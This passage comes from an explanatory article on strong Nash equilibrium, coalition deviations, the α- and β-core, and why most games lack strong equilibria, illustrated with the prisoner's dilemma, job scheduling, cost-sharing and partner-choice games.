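# Strong Nash equilibrium and the strong price of anarchy

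## Nash equilibrium, efficiency and the effect of letting players coordinate

A strong Nash equilibrium is an outcome of a game in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. The concept belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. It is stricter than the Nash equilibrium, the field's best-known notion of stability, which rules out only profitable moves by one player at a time. The strong price of anarchy measures how far the worst strong Nash equilibrium falls short of the best outcome anyone could arrange for the group. Both ideas build on older definitions, and three simple games show why someone might want a stricter test than Nash equilibrium.

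### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game has a set of players, each with a list of pure strategies, which are the definite courses of action available to that player. A profile lists one strategy for each player and so describes an outcome of the game. Every profile gives each player a numerical payoff, which the player wants to be high, or a numerical cost, which the player wants to be low. Economists tend to use payoffs and computer scientists costs, but the choice makes no substantive difference. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. They draw their strategies independently, and each player cares about the expected payoff or cost.

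Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a profile in which each player's strategy is the best available to that player as long as all the others keep theirs. In terms of costs, write $c_i(s)$ for what player $i$ pays in profile $s$, and $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$. Then $s$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$c_i(a, s_{-i}) \ge c_i(s)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $a$ of that player. A player who could switch at no loss and no gain does not upset the equilibrium. Only a strict gain does.

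Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The proof defines a rule for adjusting any profile of mixed strategies. For each player, the rule adds weight to the pure strategies that would earn more than the player's current average, with more weight for a bigger gain, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The rule is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a profile that it leaves unchanged. At that profile, no player has a strategy that would do better. Each player always uses some pure strategy that earns no more than their average, and if another strategy offered a gain, the rescaling would reduce the first strategy's probability and change the profile.

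At the start of the paper, Nash restricts the theory to participants who each act "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Under that restriction, it is right to check only whether any single player can gain by changing strategy. This is less obviously right when players can form a coalition, which is any non-empty set of players, from a single player to the whole group, who can choose their strategies together. Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2009), in *Strong price of anarchy*, agree that a profile will not last if one player can gain by leaving it. But they point out that a profile may not last even when no player can gain alone, because several players may gain by moving together.

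### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example of a bad equilibrium has two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, use the payoffs below, with the row player's first. (Their table labels the cooperative move "Confess", which in the usual story about two prisoners is the uncooperative one.)

| | Cooperate | Defect |
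|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting yields a payoff of 1 instead of 0.6 against a cooperator, and 0.2 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even when players may use mixed strategies.

Both players prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is not weakly Pareto efficient. An outcome is weakly Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes everyone strictly better off. Even the lopsided profiles, in which one player gets 1 and the other gets nothing, meet this weak condition, because no other outcome gives more to the player who gets 1. A finer comparison requires a single number for the whole group. In games with payoffs, this number is the social welfare, usually the sum of the payoffs. Here it is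 1.2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for the lopsided profiles and 0.4 for the equilibrium.

### Job scheduling and the price of anarchy

When players have costs, the corresponding number is the social cost. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) used it to study how much performance a network loses when its users act selfishly and without central direction. The paper proposed dividing the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest possible social cost. Computer scientists already had similar ratios for what an algorithm loses by not knowing the future or by having limited computing time, and this one was meant to measure the loss from a lack of coordination. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou called it the coordination ratio, and Papadimitriou later coined the name now in use, the price of anarchy. A value of 1 means that even the worst Nash equilibrium has the lowest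 possible social cost.

Their test case was a network of parallel links, which is equivalent to a job scheduling game. Each player has one job and picks a machine to run it on. The player's cost is the total load on that machine, including the player's own job, as happens when a machine switches between its jobs and they all finish at about the same time. The social cost is normally the makespan, which is the load on the busiest machine.

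Suppose there are two identical machines and four jobs, of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the two large jobs are on one machine and the two small ones are on the other, the loads are 4 and 2. The owner of a large job who switched machines would still face a load of 4, and the owner of a small job who switched would go from 2 to 5. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium with a makespan of 4, a third higher than the optimum of 3, which is achieved by putting one large and one small job on each machine. The price of anarchy always depends on how social cost is defined. If it were the sum of the four players' costs, this equilibrium would be optimal, because the sum is 12 in both assignments and no assignment gives less.

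The price of anarchy also depends on which strategies are permitted. With two machines and two jobs of size 1, the only equilibria in pure strategies put the jobs on separate machines, which is optimal. But it is also an equilibrium for each owner to toss a fair coin. Each owner then expects a load of 1.5 on either machine (their own job, plus an even chance of the other one), so neither has a reason to change. Half the time both jobs land on the same machine and the makespan is 2; otherwise it is 1, so the expected makespan is 1.5 against an optimum of 1. This loss arises entirely because the owners have no way to agree on who uses which machine. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that no equilibrium on two identical machines has a worse ratio, however many jobs there are.

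### Fair cost sharing and the two-link example

In job scheduling, company is a nuisance. In fair cost sharing it is welcome. Each player needs a connection through a network, every link has a fixed price, and the users of a link split its price equally. A player's cost is the sum of these shares:

$$c_i(s) = \sum_{e \in s_i} \frac{p_e}{n_e(s)},$$

where $s_i$ is the set of links that player $i$ uses, $p_e$ is the price of link $e$ and $n_e(s)$ is the number of its users. The shares add up to the full price, so the social cost (here the sum) is just the total price of all the links in use.

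Now suppose ten players want to connect the same two points and can each use one of two parallel links, one costing 10 and the other 1.01. If all ten share the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who switched alone to the cheaper link would pay its full cost of 1.01, so no one switches. This is a Nash equilibrium with a social cost of 10. If all ten used the cheaper link, the social cost would be 1.01 and each would pay 0.101. The price of anarchy is therefore 10/1.01, or about 9.9.

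That is nearly the worst case. In any fair cost-sharing game, a player can switch to the route that the optimum assigns to them. Even if they pay for all of it, they pay no more than the cost of the whole optimal network. So in a Nash equilibrium no player pays more than the optimal social cost, and $n$ players together pay at most $n$ times that cost.

The equilibrium on the expensive link is fragile, however. If two players move to the cheap link together, each pays 0.505 instead of 1. The eight who stay behind now pay 1.25 each, and any of them can join the cheap link for about 0.34. Kesselheim (2018), in *Price of Stability and Strong Nash Equilibria*, calls such an equilibrium "brittle" because it collapses once one player persuades another to move too. The example is stylised, as Kesselheim says, but the pattern is familiar from mediocre technologies that gained their users early and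 messaging apps that people dislike but cannot leave until their friends do. Whether a price of anarchy of 9.9 is a fair forecast for these ten players depends on whether any two of them can coordinate.

### The best equilibrium, and potential games

The two-link game has a second pure-strategy equilibrium, in which everyone uses the cheap link, and it is optimal. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues argue in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* that the best equilibrium is often the relevant one. Network users mostly deal with a protocol that proposes a solution to all of them, and each can accept it or defect. The protocol's designer will therefore look for the cheapest solution from which nobody defects. The price of stability is the social cost of this best Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. It equals 1 in the two-link game.

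Even the best Nash equilibrium can cost more than the optimum. Suppose each of ten players has a private link to a common destination, costing 1 for player one, 1/2 for player two and so on down to 1/10 for player ten. There is also a route costing 1.01 that all can share, splitting the cost equally. It is optimal for everyone to share, at 0.101 each, but player ten leaves because a private link costs 0.1. The remaining nine would then pay about 0.112 each, so player nine leaves for a link at 0.111, and the others follow one by one for the same reason. The only equilibrium has every player on a private link, at a total cost of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, so the price of stability is about 2.9.

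Anshelevich and colleagues proved that this kind of example is the worst possible: with $n$ players, the price of stability in fair cost sharing never exceeds the harmonic number $H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. The proof uses a potential function, a single number attached to each profile that tracks every player's gain from moving alone. Here a link of price $p$ with $x$ users contributes

$$p\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{x}\right)$$

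to the potential, and an unused link contributes nothing. When one player leaves a link with $x$ users, the potential loses $p/x$, exactly the share that the player was paying. When the player joins another link, the potential gains exactly the new share. So every move that saves a player money lowers the potential by the same amount. There are only finitely many profiles, and a run of such moves must stop, necessarily at a Nash equilibrium. Start the run at the optimum. The potential there is at most $H(n)$ times the optimal cost, it can only fall on the way, and it is never below the actual social cost. The equilibrium at the end therefore costs at most $H(n)$ times the optimum.

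A game with such a function is a potential game. Mansour, Ozery and Kaminker (2010), in *Computational Game Theory*, distinguish exact potentials from weighted ones. When a player moves, an exact potential changes by the same amount as that player's cost, while a weighted potential changes by a multiple of that amount that is fixed for each player. Job scheduling on identical machines has a weighted potential, half the sum of the squared loads. When the owner of a job of size $w$ moves it, this potential changes by $w$ times the change in the owner's cost. Either kind of potential guarantees a pure-strategy equilibrium, by the argument about runs of improving moves.

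A potential function, however, tracks moves by one player at a time. In the two-link game, the potential is about 29.29 when everyone uses the expensive link and 2.96 when everyone uses the cheap one. The first player to switch to the cheap link raises the potential by 0.01, and the second lowers it by 0.61. Players who move only for an immediate gain won't make the first switch, even though later switches would lower the potential to 2.96. Two players can get past the initial increase by switching together.

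### After the joint move

The two-link game supports the idea that players who can talk reach better outcomes about as well as any game could, though the idea may not hold in every game. Someone only has to suggest moving to the cheaper link. Once all ten players have moved, the agreement needs no enforcement because nobody wants to go back. A player who returned alone to the expensive link would pay 10 instead of 0.101, and even if all ten returned, each would pay 1.

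In the prisoner's dilemma, the joint move looks just as attractive beforehand. Two players who both switch from defection to cooperation each raise their payoff from 0.2 to 0.6. But either can then get 1 by defecting alone, and the other, left with 0, will defect as well to get 0.2. The players can talk and agree to cooperate, but each has a reason to break the agreement, so they would need some way to bind themselves to it.

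The prisoner's dilemma is also an exact potential game, as Andelman and colleagues note. For the payoffs above, one potential function is 0 at mutual cooperation, 0.4 when exactly one player defects and 0.6 at mutual defection. Because the game is stated in payoffs rather than costs, a profitable move by a single player raises the potential. From any outcome, such moves lead to mutual defection. Both players then gain by switching to cooperation together, which returns the potential to 0, and each can again gain by defecting alone. So if single players and pairs may both move whenever they gain, play never settles.

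## What a strong Nash equilibrium is

A strategy profile is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can raise the payoff of all its members by changing their strategies while everyone else plays as before. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1959 in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (reprinted in 2025) and restated it in this form in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960).

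In the notation for costs, let $B$ be a coalition, $t_B$ a list of new strategies for its members and $s_{-B}$ the old strategies of everyone outside it. The profile $s$ is a strong equilibrium if there is no coalition $B$ and no joint deviation $t_B$ such that

$$c_i(t_B, s_{-B}) < c_i(s) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } B.$$

For payoffs, the inequality is reversed. With ten players, the test for a strong Nash equilibrium covers 1,023 coalitions, while the test for a Nash equilibrium covers only the ten that are single players.

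In the two-link game, the profile in which all ten players use the cheap link is a strong equilibrium, because each pays 0.101 and no profile gives anyone a lower cost. The profile in which all ten use the expensive link is not, because any two players gain by switching to the cheap link together. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium and both players gain if they switch to cooperation together.

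### What follows directly from the definition

Every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because a single player counts as a coalition. It is also weakly Pareto efficient, because the whole group is a coalition and could move to any outcome that made everyone strictly better off. Similarly, for any coalition in between, the outcome must be weakly Pareto efficient in the smaller game its members play when the outsiders' strategies are held fixed. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, therefore define a strong equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium that is weakly Pareto efficient for every coalition.

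With two players, the only coalitions are each player alone and the pair, so a Nash equilibrium is strong if it is weakly Pareto efficient. With more players, that check isn't enough, as an example from Andelman and colleagues shows. Six jobs run on three identical machines. Two jobs of size 5 share one machine, for a load of 10, and each of the other machines has a job of size 4 and a job of size 3, for a load of 7. No owner gains by moving alone. The six owners can't all gain at once either. The two large jobs would have to be on separate machines, and the other four owners would each need a load below 7, which they can't get on a machine with a job of size 5. All four would have to share the third machine, which would then have a load of 14.

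Yet four of the owners can gain by moving together. The two jobs of size 3 move to the first machine, and the two jobs of size 5 take their places. The load falls from 10 to 9 for the large jobs and from 7 to 6 for the small ones. The jobs of size 4 stay where they are, and their load rises from 7 to 9. Under the definition, a coalition's deviation counts even if it harms players outside the coalition.

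Weak Pareto efficiency is also a modest guarantee about the group, since a strong equilibrium need not maximise social welfare. Suppose one player chooses between two outcomes and a second player has nothing to decide. The first outcome gives the chooser 3 and the other player 0, and the second gives them 2 and 10. Choosing the first is a strong equilibrium, because any deviation must involve the chooser, who would lose by it. Yet the total payoff is 3, compared with 12 in the second outcome. Similarly, the four-job assignment with loads of 4 and 2 is a strong equilibrium, although its makespan is a third above the optimum. To even out the loads, the owner of a small job would have to accept a load of 3 instead of 2.

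### Must every member gain?

Aumann's definition counts a joint deviation only if every member strictly gains. Braggion and colleagues also describe a stricter variant, the super strong equilibrium, which rules out any joint deviation that helps at least one member and hurts none. This difference can determine whether a game has a stable outcome.

Andelman and colleagues show this with three jobs of size 1 on two identical machines. In any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, two jobs share a machine and the third runs alone, so the owners' costs are 2, 2 and 1. This is a strong equilibrium as long as coalitions use pure strategies. The owner with a cost of 1 cannot do better. The other two could both do better only if each of their jobs ran alone, but the third job occupies one of the two machines.

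If one of the paired jobs moves to the third job's machine, it still faces a load of 2, while its former partner's load drops from 2 to 1. The partner gains and the mover loses nothing, so the original profile is not a super strong equilibrium. The new profile also has two jobs on one machine and one on the other, so it is not super strong either, for the same reason. The game therefore has a strong equilibrium but no super strong one.

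The appropriate version depends on what indifferent players do. A business partner might well move a job as a favour. Aumann's version fits better when the players are strangers who find moving even slightly inconvenient, because they would not do that favour.

### May members compensate each other?

Payment would give the mover a reason to move. The owner who stays saves 1 and can give the mover half of it, leaving each better off by a half. This assumes transferable utility, which means that members of a coalition can compensate one another, so only their total cost matters. Under this assumption, the three-job game has no stable pure-strategy profile, because two owners who share a machine can always cut their combined cost from 4 to 3.

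Transferable utility affects social welfare just as much. In the example with one chooser, the other player could offer 5 in return for the second outcome. The chooser would then get 7 instead of 3, and the other player 5 instead of 0. If the whole group can share its gains freely, it will deviate from any profile that does not maximise total payoff. Every strong equilibrium therefore maximises total payoff, but fewer profiles are strong equilibria.

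Aumann's definition does not allow side payments between coalition members, and neither does the strong price of anarchy as Andelman and colleagues use it. They contrast it with work that fixes the coalitions in advance and has each one maximise its members' total. In that work, each coalition acts as a single player, and the analysis covers only how the coalitions fare against each other.

### May coalitions randomise?

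A player who deviates alone does not need to randomise. The expected cost of a mixed strategy is an average of the costs of its pure strategies, so if the mixture beats the player's current strategy, at least one of those pure strategies does too. A coalition may need to randomise, because a mixture of joint deviations can lower every member's expected cost even when each pure joint deviation leaves some member no better off.

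The three-job game is again the example. Suppose that each of the two owners who share a machine moves to the other machine with probability $p$, independently. An owner who stays expects a load of $2 - p$, and one who moves expects $2 + p$, because the third job is there and the other mover may be as well. Each owner's expected load is therefore

$$(1-p)(2-p) + p(2+p) = 2 - p + 2p^2.$$

This is below 2 for any $p$ between 0 and 1/2, with a minimum of 1.875 at $p = 1/4$. So none of the pure-strategy equilibria remains strong once a pair may randomise.

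The game does have a strong equilibrium in mixed strategies, as Andelman and colleagues note. Two owners use one machine each and the third chooses between the machines by tossing a fair coin, which gives expected loads of 1.5, 1.5 and 2. This profile resists coalitions whose members randomise independently, but not those that use a correlated strategy, in which a single random draw determines every member's choice. For example, the coin-tosser and the owner on the first machine could agree always to use different machines, with the coin-tosser taking the first machine a quarter of the time. The coin-tosser's expected load would fall from 2 to 1.75, and the other owner's from 1.5 to 1.25. Aumann's early papers allowed coalitions to use correlated strategies.

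In larger games, letting coalition members randomise, even independently, can rule out every strong equilibrium. Andelman and colleagues proved that with at least five identical machines and more than three jobs of size 1 per machine, no profile, pure or mixed, is a 4-strong equilibrium, meaning one that resists coalitions of up to four players. With jobs of different sizes, they found a game with two identical machines and three jobs in which some pair of players can always gain by deviating together. Every job scheduling game does have a strong equilibrium if coalitions may use only pure strategies.

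Most of the literature allows only pure strategies and pure deviations. The main reason, according to Andelman and colleagues, is that strong equilibria are already scarce and mixed deviations would make them scarcer. This is a reason of convenience, since two people who can plan a joint move can also toss a coin. A better reason to discount some randomised deviations is that the members may not carry them out. In the three-job game, an owner whose partner moves with probability 1/4 expects 1.75 by staying and 2.25 by moving. Each would rather stay and let the other risk moving, and if both stay, they are back at 2.

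### What if outsiders respond?

The definition compares the current profile with one in which only the coalition's members have changed their strategies. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, considers this reasonable for a game that people play once. If they will play again, a coalition may pass up an immediate gain for fear of retaliation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting from mutual cooperation only while the other player keeps cooperating. If the other responds by defecting, the first player's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so defecting does not guarantee an improvement on 0.6.

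Aumann built this caution into the core, a concept from the theory of games in which players can make binding agreements. An outcome is in the core if no coalition can secure something better for all its members. What a coalition can secure depends on whether it or the outsiders must commit first. To rule out an outcome from the α-core, a coalition needs one joint strategy that makes every member better off whatever the outsiders do. For the β-core, it can choose a different strategy in reply to each thing the outsiders might do, as long as every member is better off each time. Both definitions let the coalition use correlated strategies.

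A three-player game from the same paper shows how the two differ. Players 1 and 2 form a coalition and player 3 is the outsider. The table lists the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

| | Outsider plays left | Outsider plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair plays top** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pair plays bottom** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The pair can make sure that neither member gets less than 0 if it knows the outsider's strategy. It answers left with bottom and right with top. If the outsider plays left with probability $r$, the pair plays top with probability $1 - r$, which gives both members exactly 0 on average. The pair cannot guarantee this if it must commit first, because any chance of top exposes player 2 to a loss against left, and any chance of bottom exposes player 1 to a loss against right.

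Coalitions can therefore do at least as much under the β rule as under the α rule, so the β-core is contained in the α-core. A strong equilibrium belongs to both if coalitions may use the same kinds of strategy in all three definitions. At a strong equilibrium, no coalition has a reply to the outsiders' current strategies that benefits all its members, so no coalition can have such a reply to every strategy the outsiders might choose.

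With two players, the α-core and the β-core coincide. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has no strong equilibrium, they contain mutual cooperation. They also contain random mixtures of mutual cooperation and an outcome where only one player defects, as long as the worse-off player's expected payoff is at least 0.2.

A deviating coalition can sometimes do better when outsiders react than when they stay passive. Suppose two friends choose between two restaurants. Each gets 2 for eating together at their own favourite, 1 for eating together at the other's and 0 for eating alone. Both ways of eating together are strong equilibria. But the friend who gets 1 might switch restaurants anyway, expecting the other to follow. Under the definition, this switch lowers that friend's payoff from 1 to 0, because the other friend's choice is held fixed. A strong equilibrium therefore rules out beneficial joint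 deviations against fixed outsiders, but a coalition may still gain if its deviation leads the outsiders to adjust in its favour.

### When the α-core exists

The α-core is easier to satisfy than strong equilibrium, and it is non-empty in many games. *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution* (Scarf, 1970; journal version 1971) proved that this holds if each player's strategies form a closed, bounded and convex set and the payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave. Convexity means that any blend of two strategies is also a strategy. Quasi-concavity means that if two profiles each give a player at least a given payoff, so does any profile on the straight line between them.

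Three players are enough to see why quasi-concavity helps. Suppose each of the three pairs can guarantee its members an improvement on some outcome. Write $x_1^{12}$ for player 1's part in the plan of players 1 and 2, and so on. Each player now adopts the strategy halfway between their parts in their two plans. The resulting profile lies halfway between

$$(x_1^{12},\, x_2^{12},\, x_3^{23}) \quad \text{and} \quad (x_1^{13},\, x_2^{23},\, x_3^{13}).$$

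In the profile on the left, players 1 and 2 carry out their plan, so player 1 improves whatever player 3 does. In the profile on the right, players 1 and 3 carry out theirs, and player 1 improves again. By quasi-concavity, player 1 also improves at the halfway point, and the same argument works for players 2 and 3. So if every pair can object to an outcome, all three players prefer some other outcome, which means rival pairs cannot keep overturning every agreement the whole group might reach.

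The conditions suit games in which players choose quantities, such as how much to produce. They often fail in games with a few discrete options, even if players may randomise. For example, each friend gets at least 1 when both go to the same restaurant, whichever one it is, but expects only 0.75 if both toss a coin. *The existence of TU α-core in normal form games* (1999) shows that, with transferable utility, the α-core of a market in which several firms sell the same product is non-empty if every firm's profit function is continuous and concave. Concavity is a stronger condition than quasi-concavity.

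The β-core has no comparable guarantee. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, report Scarf's finding that games with an empty β-core are easy to construct. Their own theorem extends the existence result for the α-core to players who cannot rank all outcomes consistently. They also show that whether the core is empty depends on how freely outsiders can respond to a coalition. Suppose that, in an economy where people trade goods, outsiders may respond only with trades they could actually carry out. This limits their threats and makes it easier for a coalition to object, so with three traders the core may be empty. They prove that the core is non-empty under an intermediate rule, which restricts outsiders less than this but more than the usual α-core does.

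### Strong equilibrium in a game without end

Repeated play gives a reason to choose the β-core over the α-core. Aumann's 1959 paper defined the supergame, in which the same players repeat a game forever and judge the result by their long-run average payoff. Aumann showed in 1961 that the payoffs of the supergame's strong equilibria are exactly those in the β-core of the single game.

To see why, take a list of payoffs in the β-core, one for each player. The players follow a schedule that produces these payoffs on average. If a coalition abandons the schedule, the outsiders switch permanently to a strategy that prevents the coalition from making all its members better off than under the schedule. Such a strategy exists because otherwise the coalition could respond to anything the outsiders did in a way that made all its members better off, and the payoffs would not be in the β-core. Any gains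 the coalition made before the punishment began do not affect its members' averages over infinitely many rounds.

Now suppose that a coalition does have a good reply to everything the outsiders can do. Whatever plan the outsiders follow, their choice in each round, possibly random, depends on what has happened so far. The coalition can reply to that choice in each round, so no punishment deters it. The β-core is the right core here because a coalition in a repeated game can adapt from round to round and never needs a single strategy that works against every response.

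In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players can cooperate until one of them defects, and then defect forever. A player who defects alone lowers their average payoff from 0.6 to 0.2, and no joint deviation gives both players more than 0.6. Mutual cooperation is therefore the outcome of a strong equilibrium in the repeated game, although the one-shot game has no strong equilibrium.

In an example from Aumann's 1960 paper, player 1 can either end the game, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 then chooses which of them gets 6, and the other gets 0. No fixed pair of pure choices can last, because player 1 will not accept 0 when 2 is available, player 2 will not accept 0 when 1 is available, and both prefer an average of 3 to ending the game immediately. In the supergame, where the game is repeated, player 1 can pass every time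 while player 2 alternates between the two options, so that each averages 3. If player 2 starts to keep every 6, player 1 can end each later round without passing.

Results of this kind for single deviators are called folk theorems. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) describes the standard version, in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each player better off than the others could force that player to be. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would allow an average payoff of 0.3 each, just above the punishment level. Aumann's version rules that out because both players would gain by moving to full cooperation. Requiring that groups also be deterred leaves fewer outcomes, and sometimes none, since some games have an empty β-core.

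### Is the definition too demanding?

Braggion and colleagues report a common criticism of strong equilibrium, which is that it allows for unlimited private communication. In a game with ten players, any of the 1,023 possible coalitions may meet in secret, agree on a plan and act on it, without worrying that another coalition is plotting at the same time. In a large group, most of these coalitions would never meet.

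The definition also assumes that the members of a coalition keep their word. Mutual defection fails the test because the players could agree to cooperate, even though each would have a reason to break that agreement. This assumption was less strange in its original setting, since Aumann's 1959 paper dealt with cooperative games. As Aumann explains in *Repeated Games*, cooperative theory assumes that players can enforce contracts. Where they cannot, an agreement that the players would break hardly threatens the original outcome. Coalition-proof equilibrium, a weaker concept, therefore ignores a joint deviation if some smaller group of the deviators would deviate from it in turn.

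Assuming that every coalition can talk freely and enforce its plans only makes the test for a strong equilibrium harder to pass. A profile that passes it is also stable when communication is difficult or agreements are hard to enforce, because those obstacles only remove possible deviations. Andelman and colleagues therefore call strong equilibrium "a very robust notion" where it exists. Someone who finds a strong equilibrium does not need to know who can talk to whom, or whether their agreements would hold. But play may still settle in a game with no strong equilibrium, because coalitions may be unable to organise or keep to the deviations that would upset a given profile.

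## Why most games have no strong equilibrium

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but many have no strong equilibrium. One reason is that what suits each player individually may be bad for all of them together, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Another is that overlapping coalitions can want incompatible outcomes. Either problem alone can rule out a strong equilibrium. Randomising, the usual remedy when no pure profile is stable, almost never works here because a strong equilibrium in mixed strategies requires a coincidence in the payoffs.

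### When individual and group interests diverge

A strong equilibrium must be both a Nash equilibrium and weakly Pareto efficient, and no profile of the prisoner's dilemma is both. Dubey (1983; journal version 1986), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, showed that the same conflict between the two conditions is normal when players choose from a continuous range and their payoffs vary smoothly. In Dubey's illustration, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each loses the squared distance between the chosen pair and their own favourite pair.

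Suppose two people share an office. The first controls the heating and the second controls the lighting, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first would most like heating at 0.2 and lighting at 0.4, while the second would most like 0.6 and 0.8. Each person's loss is the sum of the squared distances between the actual settings and their favourites. Each does best by setting their own dial to their favourite value, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is heating at 0.2 and lighting at 0.8, where each loses 0.16. If they agreed on the midpoint, with heating at 0.4 and lighting at 0.6, each would lose only 0.08, but each would then want to turn their own dial back.

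They can both gain because each can help the other while barely raising their own cost. At the equilibrium, the first person has the heating exactly where they want it, so raising it by 0.01 increases their cost by only 0.0001 and lowers the second person's by 0.0079. The second person can adjust the lighting to help the first, with an equally small increase in their own cost. If they make both changes, both have lower costs than at the equilibrium.

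The general argument starts from what efficiency requires. Write $\nabla u_i$ for the list of rates at which player $i$'s payoff changes with each choice that any player makes. If a profile is efficient and nobody is at the limit of their range, there must be weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \nabla u_i = 0.$$

Otherwise some small joint change would raise every player's payoff. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's payoff is flat with respect to their own choices. In the office, the two lists are therefore

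$$\left(0,\ \frac{\partial u_1}{\partial s_2}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \left(\frac{\partial u_2}{\partial s_1},\ 0\right),$$

and suitable weights exist only if one of the two remaining rates is zero. This means that the equilibrium is efficient only if the two people agree on the best heating or on the best lighting.

Now suppose there are more players or more choices, and the players choose $r$ numbers in total. A Nash equilibrium must satisfy $r$ equations, one for each number. Typically, only isolated points satisfy $r$ equations in $r$ unknowns. Efficiency adds at least one more equation, which those points would satisfy only by coincidence.

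Dubey's theorem applies to games with any number of players and twice continuously differentiable payoffs. Each player's strategy set is a simplex, the set of ways to divide a fixed total among several options. The argument also works for more general shapes. Except in special cases, such a game has finitely many Nash equilibria. If one of them is efficient, at least one player is at a vertex of their strategy set, putting the whole total on one option. If one of them is a strong equilibrium, all players, with at most one exception, are at vertices.

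"Except in special cases" means here that the conclusions hold for an open and dense set of payoff functions. The set is dense because an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can bring any game into it, and open because a sufficiently small change cannot take a game out. Dubey uses "strong" for what this report calls a super strong equilibrium, but the proof needs only the condition on the weights. Weakly efficient profiles also satisfy that condition, so the conclusion covers Aumann's definition too.

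Vertices matter because a player at the end of a range can move in only one direction. Suppose both people in the office want the room colder than the lowest setting allows. The first leaves the heating at 0, and the second sets the lighting to their own taste. Turning up the heating would hurt both of them, and changing the lighting would hurt the second, so this is a strong equilibrium. It also survives small changes in their tastes.

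Apart from special cases, a smooth game can have a strong equilibrium only where all the players, or all but one, are at a limit of what they can choose. If every player has room to move at a Nash equilibrium, as firms usually do when they set prices, some joint change would almost always benefit them all. The gain may be too small, though, for the players to bother making a deal.

### Conflict between coalitions

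With three or more players, efficiency is not enough to make an equilibrium strong. Suppose three players each name one of the other two as a partner, and two players form a pair if they name each other. Player 1 prefers player 2, player 2 prefers player 3, and player 3 prefers player 1. A player gets 2 for being with their preferred partner, 1 for being with the other one and 0 for being alone.

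| Pair that forms | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets | Pair that would rather form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 and 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 2 |

Each pair can form in a Nash equilibrium. Take players 1 and 2, and suppose that player 3 names player 1. Player 1 already has their preferred partner. Player 2 would rather be with player 3, but player 3 is naming someone else, so player 2 would end up alone by switching. Player 3 can't find a partner by switching either. (If player 3 named player 2 instead, player 2 would switch without any need for coordination, so the choice of the player left out does matter.)

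Each of these three equilibria is also efficient. The payoffs add up to 3 when a pair forms and to 0 when none does, so no player can do better unless another does worse. The whole group therefore has no reason to leave any of them, and neither does any single player.

If players 1 and 2 are paired, players 2 and 3 can both gain by naming each other instead. Player 2's payoff rises from 1 to 2, and player 3's from 0 to 1. Player 1 is now alone but still names player 2, so the result is again a Nash equilibrium. Players 3 and 1 can then both gain by naming each other, and after that players 1 and 2 can do the same. If no pair forms, some player can form one by changing the name they give. So no pure profile is a strong equilibrium.

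The game has no strong equilibrium in mixed strategies either. If player 3 expected less than 1 in such an equilibrium, players 2 and 3 could both gain by naming each other, unless player 2 already expected 2. But player 2 can expect 2 only by being paired with player 3 for certain, which gives player 3 a payoff of 1. The same reasoning applies to the other players, so everyone must expect at least 1. Since the payoffs never add up to more than 3, everyone must expect exactly 1, which requires some pair to form every time and each pair to form a third of the time. Each player must then name each of the others with positive probability. If they choose independently, they will sometimes name one another in a circle and no pair will form, which contradicts the requirement that a pair always forms.

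Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of strong equilibria to players who belong to several coalitions with incompatible aims. In the partner game, player 2 can help to form two different pairs, and whatever keeps one pair from wanting to deviate may make the other want to. The prisoner's dilemma also fits this description if single players count as coalitions, since each player alone wants to defect while the pair wants to cooperate. A contract binding both prisoners to cooperate would satisfy them both, but in the partner game, a contract between any two players leaves out a third who could offer one of them a better deal.

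Neither failure depends on the exact payoffs. In the partner game, every deviation needed to rule out the pure profiles raises each deviating player's payoff by at least 1, so it would still be profitable if every payoff changed slightly.

### Strong equilibria that rely on chance

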